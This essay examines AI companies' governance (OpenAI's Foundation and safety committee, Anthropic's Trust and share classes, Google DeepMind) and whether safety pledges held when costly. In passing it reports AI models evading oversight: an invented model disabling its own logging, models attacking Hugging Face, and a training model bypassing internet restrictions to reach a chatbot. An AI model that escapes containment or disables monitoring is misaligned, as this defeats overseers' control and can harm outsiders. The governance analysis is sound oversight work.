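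Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, though in a milder form. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in July 2024 that the company had put them in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce old ones against anyone raising safety concerns.

Agreements like these damage honest reporting in a way outsiders can't see. Before May 2024, someone might have taken the silence of OpenAI's former staff as a sign that they were content, when some of them had signed away the right to complain. Silence is slightly better evidence of contentment now, but it is still weak, because former employees still owe the company confidentiality, and those with unsold shares lose money if their criticism lowers the price. Anyone considering a job at one of these companies should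 ask to see the exit agreement before signing the employment contract.

### Pay, promotion and computing power

Leaving a frontier company can be expensive even without such an agreement. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute advertised research posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000. Anthropic's base pay for senior engineers is about twice the top of that range, before any shares. The comparison is rough, since the jobs and the cost of living differ, but the gap is large enough to matter to a researcher with a San Francisco mortgage. It also makes the remaining staff's opinions harder to interpret, because people who care a lot about money are more likely to stay, and so are people who think the company is doing good.

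Promotion is harder to study from documents, because a company has to explain in its prospectus how top executives earn their pay, but not what gets a safety researcher promoted. An applicant can still ask who on the safety team was promoted recently and for what work. If every promotion was for a paper or a launch, the company probably has the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which staff neglect work that nobody measures.

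A researcher who resigns also loses access to unreleased models and to most of the computing power. The $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes within a year is more than 40 times what the US government gave to non-defence academic AI research in 2021. Most of the company's computing presumably serves customers and trains models, so a safety team gets less than this comparison suggests, but few other employers could offer a small fraction of it. Someone whose research needs a frontier model therefore has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the two or three companies that could provide one.

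This dependence might explain why some company researchers rarely criticise their employers in public, but it isn't the only explanation. In the discussion of *Safety researchers should take public stance*, a commenter who defends working inside the companies argued that speaking out would, in their own view, be net negative for the world, and reminded readers that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis". What a researcher wrote before joining, or writes after leaving and selling the shares, can help to tell disagreement from dependence.

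## Legal powers of boards, trusts and founders

A chief executive who would lose billions from a delay may still have to accept one if somebody else can order it. Suppose the invented researcher whose model switched off its own logging gets her result confirmed, and the chief executive accepts the risk and approves the launch anyway. Whether anyone can still stop it depends on company charters, trust agreements and regulators' conditions. An outsider can ask the same questions about each organisation:

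- Who appoints the people meant to protect the mission, and who can remove them?
- Which decisions can they block without anyone else's consent?
- Who can take them to court if they neglect their duty?
- What information and staff do they have?
- Who can amend or abolish their power?

A bad answer to the last question can cancel good answers to the rest. For example, a safety committee that can veto every release has little power if the chief executive can dissolve it at any time.

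Legal documents are evidence of the powers people hold, but only weak evidence of whether they will use them. A director may hold a veto for ten years and never use it. The documents are more conclusive when a power is missing. If only executives can stop a launch, outsiders have to rely on those executives, however distinguished the company's advisers are.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its veto

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit business in 2019. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's chair wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit "remains in control".

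The nonprofit used to have broader control, with authority over the management of the whole business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, let the restructuring go ahead after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) analyses these conditions, under which only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors. Either the Foundation or a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors, but the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

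If the Foundation votes its 26% stake against a removal, the other shareholders need about 90% of the remaining shares to reach two-thirds. Selling new shares in an IPO could make removal easier by diluting the Foundation's stake. If it fell to 15%, for example, they would need about 78% of the rest. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, but a director who knows that investors can remove her may pay more attention to their interests even if they never hold a vote.

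The directors of OpenAI's for-profit company must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity when they decide on safety and security. On other matters, they may balance the mission against shareholders' interests. If a delay would cost shareholders $2 billion and slightly reduce the risk of a serious accident, the directors aren't allowed to count the shareholders' loss, although they could still argue that the company needs the $2 billion for safety research. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule doesn't explicitly cover other decisions where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. By September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security".

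The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. It could therefore overrule the chief executive in the invented case, and it has delayed real models. Its chair can't sit on the company's board. The Foundation is also entitled to the access it needs to the company's research, models and employees. But the full extent of the committee's authority apparently depends on a September 2024 document that OpenAI hasn't released.

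The committee's weakness is probably its lack of independent information. In its September 2026 assessment, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone specifically to oversee the company, though it had hired people to make grants. The committee's members are part-time and, without staff of their own, depend largely on the company to tell them what has gone wrong. They would learn of the researcher's 3 runs in 200 only if somebody included the result in a briefing. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI told the committee about the containment failures that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

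Besides its existing stake, the Foundation has another reason to want growth. It will receive an undisclosed number of extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, so a tenfold rise would value it at roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this incentive could bias the committee towards speed.

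### Directors who sit on both boards

The power to appoint and remove directors is a weaker check when the same people sit on both boards. At the restructuring, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. If the company's directors approved a reckless release, most of the people responsible for removing them would be those same directors.

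The attorneys general required OpenAI to have at least one more director who sits only on the Foundation's board within a year, by 28 October 2026. Ten months in, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not named one and had instead added two people to both boards. By 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation had announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and its safety committee, and that he would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The announcement doesn't say that he fills the required seat, but his position fits the requirement, so OpenAI seems to have met the deadline.

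Christiano has strong expertise for the role. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's equivalent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, until he left for a government post in April 2024. His service on both companies' oversight bodies suggests that few people have both the technical knowledge and the independence the job requires. As an observer, he can hear the company board's discussions without having a company director's duty to its shareholders.

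According to a footnote to the announcement, he will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations in his other job, as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. He keeps his full role on OpenAI's safety committee, but the government can't use one of its most experienced advisers to evaluate any company's models.

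Kolter and Christiano, who owe no duties to the company's shareholders, are still a small minority on the Foundation's board. They have more influence on the safety committee, where Kolter sets the agenda as chair and Christiano can tell when a technical briefing leaves something out. The attorneys general required the other directors to take annual training on their separate duties to each board. This may help directors who want to keep the roles separate, but it gives outsiders no way to know which role a director had in mind when voting.

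### The attorneys general as outside enforcers

If the Foundation's directors fail to act, the two attorneys general can go to court. In principle, they could intervene if the Foundation's board failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. They can also enforce the 20 conditions.

The attorneys general can get information before a scandal occurs. Senior company executives must be available to meet their offices at least quarterly, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the Foundation's rights over the company, and pay for experts to help them assess it.

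This last condition is relevant to who can abolish the Foundation's power. The Foundation must approve changes that would weaken its oversight, but most of its directors also run the company that might want those changes. The attorneys general are the only people in the process who sit on neither board. However, 21 days is a short time to analyse a transaction worth hundreds of billions of dollars, they have many other duties, and their successors may care less about this one.

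OpenAI could ask them to relax the conditions. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if it did so because the structure was making it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's appointment powers and the committee's rights will survive an IPO.

Some of OpenAI's older promises are weaker than they look. Its charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The attorneys general made the company adopt the charter as its principles, but this commitment is not in the certificate of incorporation. According to Not For Private Gain, including it there would make it legally binding on the company. OpenAI also dropped an earlier arrangement that reserved the governance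 of AGI for the nonprofit.

### Anthropic's Trust and its founders' share

Anthropic was never a charity, so when it designed its structure, no attorney general had a charitable mission to protect. Instead, it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and gave it a special class of shares. Anthropic said in 2023 that the Trust would elect a growing number of directors, reaching a majority within four years, and that investors would elect one.

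Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trustees must consult the company on certain important matters, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Consultation gives them information they would otherwise lack, but it also means they hear management's view before they act.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 added powers for the founders and employees. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share:

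| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One vote per share on general matters |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of all votes on general matters, including electing the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
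| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires |

Only classes A and N have a claim on the company's profits. The founders' 50.1% of the vote doesn't shrink if Anthropic issues more shares or the founders sell theirs. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that 50.1%, so any four of the seven can decide a general shareholder vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* also notes.

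In the invented case, the Trust couldn't halt the launch or dismiss the chief executive itself. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust can act only through the board. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with people who would overrule the chief executive. That could work for a dispute lasting months, such as whether the company takes security seriously, but it would be slow for a launch due next Tuesday. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Anyone comparing it with OpenAI's should ask whether Anthropic's committee can stop a release on its own.

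On a small board, a single vacancy can also remove a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), reports that in October 2026, before the listing, the Trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats. But one of the four had been empty since May, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive usually broke ties. So for at least four months the Trust lacked the majority it was entitled to, because the trustees hadn't filled a seat.

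Zvi Mowshowitz's review in thezvi describes one of the Trust's seats after the listing as "trickier" than the others. A restriction on even one seat matters because a majority requires four of the seven. If the Trust needs the founders' consent to fill the seventh seat, for example, it can choose only three directors freely and can't be sure of winning a vote that the founders oppose.

Under Delaware law, shareholders who together hold at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance profit with the public interest. At Anthropic's offer price that is about 24,000 shares, which a determined charity could buy. But the law protects directors' informed, disinterested decisions unless no sensible person would have approved them, so most claims that a model wasn't ready would probably fail. People who own no shares can't bring this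 kind of case, even if the model might harm them.

### Who can end the Trust

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment, and the 2023 design let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the Trust gained seats, because Anthropic expected to have less need to adjust the structure later, when the stakes would be higher.

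Outsiders soon asked how large these majorities were and whether a few big investors could reach them. For *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, ailabwatch obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware and found some of the voting thresholds, but most of the questions remained. In an October 2026 post, loops found no way in the charter for shareholders to convert the Trust's share without the Trust's consent, and inferred that the power to dissolve the Trust must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement or a separate voting agreement that might limit whom the Trust can appoint.

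The listing also seems to have changed who can use this power. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. In any vote that counts the founders' share, outside investors need the founders' support to win, since everyone else has 49.9%. In 2023 the main worry was that investors would remove trustees who cost them money. Now trustees who want to overrule the chief executive also have to consider whether his co-founders and staff would side with him.

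Employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which probably favours people who care about the mission. These employees could be a sensible check on a Trust that behaves badly, but they are hardly neutral, because their causes lose money when the share price falls and they work for the executives whom the Trust may be trying to restrain.

The founders' power can expire. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in their voting company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the founders' and employees' special shares, about 18 months in all. If only three founders remained, any two of them could still direct the 50.1%, so the arrangement could last a very long time, with fewer people in control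 as founders left.

Once the special shares are gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters story on KSL. This makes it harder to take over the board quickly, and the Trust would become the most powerful body in the company. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility of someone with no commitment to its mission acquiring the Trust's share. Directors would still have to follow the public benefit rules in the company's charter. But if AI advances as fast as Anthropic expects, most of the decisions that worry people will come while the founders are still in charge.

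### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

DeepMind's founders wanted more independence than they got. When Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never publicly named the members. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for a separate legal structure, at one point proposing something like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company shouldn't control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research groups, to form Google DeepMind.

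Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the votes. The laboratory's own executives lead the internal councils that review safety. Nobody outside Alphabet's management and board has the right to halt a release, and Alphabet can reorganise the laboratory or its councils at any time.

No separate body can overrule Google DeepMind's executives, so an outsider who wants to know whether an unwelcome finding would change a decision has to judge those executives and their past decisions. This doesn't make Google DeepMind more reckless than its competitors. Its executives can stop a launch, and Alphabet can afford the delay more easily than a company that sells only AI.

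### Guardians who do too little or too much

OpenAI's Foundation directors and Anthropic's trustees are mission guardians, people empowered to put an organisation's mission before its investors' profit. The usual criticism is that they will do too little. The company needs investors' money, its partners want products, and its staff own shares. On this view, guardians gradually give in because they have no comparable reward for resisting these pressures.

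In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) accept that this can happen but argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors can't dismiss them, and nobody can design a bonus for benefiting humanity. Guardians may therefore act on their own idea of the mission, losing investors a lot of money and setting the mission back, a combination Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

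The main example is the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a separate board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and its "social mission", while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about 20 years, the board and Unilever settled disagreements in private.

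In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors, led by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Customers boycotted Unilever, several US states sold its securities, and an activist investor got involved. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and its chief executive resigned during the dispute. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to continue permanently the sales the directors had tried to end. Unilever spun off its ice-cream businesses in 2025.

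Fried and Reiter count OpenAI as their second case, because its directors tried to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 and most of them lost their own seats instead. They think Anthropic has avoided the same trouble perhaps because investors there could remove the guardians, an arrangement they call a "kill switch". They predict that few companies will choose guardians without one. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of these disputes, though not which side called him.)

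### How far the ice-cream case goes

Three companies are a very small sample, and only two of them had guardians whom investors couldn't remove. Even if those two had been picked at random, two failures out of two would give a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 100% for the true failure rate. Fried and Reiter admit that guardians might work well elsewhere for decades or indefinitely. They leave out foundation-controlled companies such as Novo Nordisk because the foundations' missions rarely conflict with investors' interests. This exclusion is a reasonable way to isolate the problem, but it leaves very little evidence about how often guardians fail.

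Guardians exist to give up profit when the mission requires it, so harm to investors isn't evidence that the mission failed, either. A guardian who never cost investors anything would be hard to distinguish from one who did nothing. Fried and Reiter agree, so their test also requires damage to the mission. On that test, the Ben & Jerry's directors clearly failed over sales in Israel. But their social mission covered much more than one licence, and a fair verdict on the whole arrangement would have to include what they won during 20 years of private disagreements, which nobody outside knows.

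Another explanation for the case is that the directors' power to block was weaker than their job security. Unilever couldn't dismiss them, so by Fried and Reiter's definition they were fully insulated. But it could give the licensee what it needed without their agreement, so they had started a dispute that Unilever could end. Someone designing an AI company's governance could conclude from this that guardians need less power or, equally, that they need a clearer veto. OpenAI's safety committee has something closer to a veto, since it can halt a release directly.

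Fried and Reiter are more convincing when they acknowledge that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. Investors have little reason to remove a guardian for delaying a model by a week, but a strong reason to remove one for cancelling the company's most profitable product, which may be the decision for which the public most needs a guardian. The same is true of founders and employees who can overrule the guardian, though they may care more about the mission than outside investors do.

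The two kinds of error also have different consequences in AI. A safety committee that halts a harmless model for three months loses investors money and makes customers wait, but one that allows the release of a dangerous model may expose people with no connection to the company to harm. Fried and Reiter recognise that AI, unlike ice cream, could threaten humanity, and say they don't know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society overall. But they add that a halt at one company may achieve little if competitors without guardians take over the abandoned business.

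## Whether commitments held when they became costly

Legal documents show what a board could do about an unwelcome finding. Outsiders can learn how an organisation tends to act by checking whether it kept its past promises, especially those that became hard to keep.

Keeping a promise that requires sacrifice is much better evidence of trustworthiness than making one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 in 100 trustworthy organisations would delay a finished product for two months over a safety worry, but only 20 in 100 untrustworthy ones would. If a reader starts at even odds that an organisation is trustworthy and then sees it delay a product in this way, the probability rises to 75%.

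A delay is evidence that a company keeps its commitments only if it costs the company more than it saves. A company whose model has just broken into someone else's computers may stop training to avoid a lawsuit, and an untrustworthy company would probably do the same.

### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said this work would receive 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

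The words "to date" limited the pledge to computing power OpenAI had already secured. If it had secured 100,000 chips by that July (another invented figure), it would have owed the team the use of 20,000. Once the company had a million chips, 20,000 would be 2% of them. Keeping the pledge would have been hardest in the first year, when chips were scarce and product teams wanted them too.

The team lasted ten months, until Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded it. Fortune, relying on about half a dozen unnamed people, reported that the team never got close to the 20% it was promised and that OpenAI repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and, as TIME reported, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman acknowledged the criticism and said the company had a lot more to do.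 OpenAI said it was moving the team's work into its other research groups, but that doesn't explain why it reportedly refused the team chips.

The team no longer exists, so it can't receive what OpenAI promised it. OpenAI could argue that it still had three years to deliver, because the announcement didn't specify whether the team would get an equal amount each year or most of it at the end. Even so, this is one of the clearest cases of a company failing to give safety researchers the means to do their work.

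### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's board could fire him and that this was important. The board fired him on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

The board's decision to dismiss Altman put a company worth more than $80 billion at risk. Microsoft, its main investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had a financial stake in a pending share sale. Altman got his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

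The promise held for less than a week. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone stay and work for his successor. They also gave very little explanation, which can't have helped them win over the staff.

Sam Altman's dismissal by OpenAI's board wasn't clearly about safety. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the dismissal. The dismissal is better evidence about how much power the board had than about how OpenAI would treat an alarming test result. Two of the directors who voted for it, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later argued that self-regulation would be unenforceable against such large profit incentives.

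Investors in Anthropic asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, that weekend whether the same thing could happen there. According to TIME, he told them it couldn't. That answer would have reassured investors, but perhaps not people who hoped that Anthropic's overseers could overrule its management.

### OpenAI's delays and its safety frameworks

The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit has since used its power more quietly. In May 2026, its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up models at other times. Not For Private Gain reports that Kolter said nobody at the company pushed back.

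This is sworn testimony, so it deserves more weight than a press statement. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. Kolter's description would fit either a two-day wait for missing results or a two-month wait that let a competitor launch first. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that the committee has only asked for delays they didn't mind.

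OpenAI's written rules faced a harder test in August 2026. *Preparedness Framework v2* (2025) requires the company to sufficiently minimise the risks of a model with "High" capability before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly.

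The framework didn't specify safeguards for Critical models because OpenAI planned to write them before any model reached that level. On 7 August, the company determined that its Astra model might have Critical hacking ability, but it still hadn't written the safeguards. The framework was by then 16 months old. OpenAI had committed to reviewing it at least once a year, and may have done so without changing it. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising safeguards when it should have been applying existing rules.

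OpenAI acted on its finding by pausing some of its work on Astra. It therefore kept its commitment to have safeguards during development, which was expensive, but failed to write them down in advance, as it had also committed to do. Because writing them down would have cost little, this failure is more consistent with poor planning than with greed.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It omits several commitments in the older Preparedness Framework, including the commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches the Critical level. It mostly covers models released to outsiders, but extends to some internal uses in which a model might evade oversight. OpenAI said when announcing it that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and that the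 new document applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal duties.

OpenAI faces penalties under California law for breaking the narrower framework, but not for breaking promises found only in the broader one. This isn't proof of bad faith, since most companies' lawyers would advise putting no more than necessary into an enforceable document. But comparing the two frameworks gives outsiders a rough way to tell which promises OpenAI can be fined for breaking and which it can revise.

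### Two training pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs gave more evidence that the model would behave well. That run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused great cost and delay, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

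OpenAI had reasons of its own to pause. Its models had attacked Hugging Face weeks earlier, and it was losing safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the company was making a legitimate effort, but that more researchers would have left without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Toner, the former director, called the pause a positive sign.

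The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. A model in training that was not supposed to have live internet access found a gap in the system that looks up web addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI then stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested its systems further. It also permanently abandoned the model involved in the incident.

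This pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Before it ended, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company then resumed training without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's own testing agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection.

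A smaller commitment seems to have failed in the same incident. In August OpenAI had said that after a highest-priority alert, its teams were expected to pause the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. In September the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after someone acknowledged the alert. If it was a highest-priority alert, OpenAI missed its new deadline by about two hours. The company then gave up 11 days of training to fix the problem, and has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

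OpenAI has said that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The complaint is fair, and other companies can make the same one about OpenAI.

A less noticed pause may be better evidence of caution. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks because the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI published this on 20 July, the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so public anger over that attack can't have prompted the pause.

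### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

Anthropic has changed its most important promise more openly. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each one needed. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The commitment didn't depend on what other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

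Version 3.0 replaced that commitment in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, such as those that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If its lead were three months, this promise would delay the model by about three months at most, even if the safeguards took longer. In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will delay until its own precautions are at least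 as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It argues that if careful companies paused while careless ones went ahead, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances, and says in version 3.4 that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

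The argument is reasonable and may be right. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it was already competing with OpenAI and Google. It withdrew an unconditional promise before keeping it required a sacrifice, so nobody will learn whether the company would have kept it.

Some earlier changes were smaller but made closer to a deadline. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that the company no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The company said that few employees could steal a model, and that the relevant weapons risk was more likely to come from users bypassing a model's safeguards. That may be correct, but the timing raises the question of whether the company could have met the old standard.

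The company has also reported its own failures. According to Anthropic's (2026) log, in its first year under the policy it finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had encouraged rushed work. This could be a sensible correction or a case of moving the deadline after missing it, but the first seems more likely because the delay was only three days.

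### Models that Anthropic held back

Anthropic gave up more by restricting the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking. In April 2026 it made the model available only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, and in June it released a model of the same class to the public with extra safeguards. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

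The policy's two promises to delay depend on automated research, not hacking, so Anthropic seems to have chosen this delay when it was not required to. The restriction also brought publicity and grateful partners, and the estimate of the lost lead comes from the chief executive. Still, no accident had forced the company to act, and it gave up months of general sales of its best model. We think this is some of the strongest evidence in its favour.

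Anthropic's position on slowing down changed during 2026. In mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic committed to only one of the three proposed steps on its own, admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with access similar to an employee's. The other two steps needed agreement between companies and then between governments.

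On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei went further. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his announcement that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its work on alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of it, and OpenAI's 11 days used up about an eighth. Six weeks of Anthropic's computing bill for the next year would come to about $8 billion, but that far overstates the cost of the delay, since the computers presumably did other work.

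Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research into its successors. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, objects that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one. In October, Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors, so the blog accepts that the schedule changed in some way. It also notes that the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. A delay is a weaker signal if it doesn't trouble shareholders.

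Amodei's other statements leave it unclear how long Anthropic would wait. On the day of the listing, he wrote that it would take "as long as is necessary" and would not give in to business or political pressure, Hindustan Times reported. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it believed AI couldn't be built safely. The listing-day message would require Anthropic to keep waiting even if a careless rival were about to overtake it, whereas its own policy would not. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes accepts a near-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

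### A late report from Google DeepMind

In July 2023 Google and other AI companies promised the White House that they would publish safety reports for all significant new public models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. It published the model card, a short document on the model's testing and limits, on 16 April, 22 days later. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish the card when it made the model generally available.

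A safety report is meant to inform members of the public, who could already use this model. The explanation has some basis, since companies do release unfinished models to learn from them, but exempting "experimental" releases lets a company decide when its promise begins.

Google could easily have kept the promise. The testing was done, so it only had to write up the results or delay the launch by about three weeks. A company may care a good deal about safety and still break a promise that would be ruinous to keep, but one that misses an easy promise probably had nobody with the authority to hold a launch until the paperwork was ready. Being three weeks late is a minor failure in itself, but it suggests that Google would also have had trouble keeping a more demanding promise.

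### Learning, competition, or a promise that never bound

Organisations that change a commitment usually say they have learned something, and often they have. They may also be giving in to competition, or never have meant it to bind them. Their public explanations can sound much the same in each case.

For the Superalignment pledge, OpenAI's schedule of who got which chips between July 2023 and May 2024, along with the team's requests and the replies, would settle the matter. If OpenAI never entered the 20% in the schedule, it probably never meant to deliver it. If it entered the 20% and then cut it when a competitor launched a model, competition is the likely reason. If the team handed back chips it couldn't use, OpenAI had promised too much. Leike's complaint makes that last possibility unlikely.

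When internal papers aren't available, the dates of rule changes can help show whether a company was responding to something it had learned. Such changes should sometimes make rules stricter, and they shouldn't come mainly in the weeks before a rule takes effect. Anthropic's record is mixed. It loosened its insider rule just before applying the standard, but in April 2026 it gave its Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The reason for Version 3.0 is clearer, since Anthropic itself named competition. Amodei's change of mind in September looks more like learning. He pointed to two developments from that summer, the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing part in building its successors, and the company's plans became stricter.

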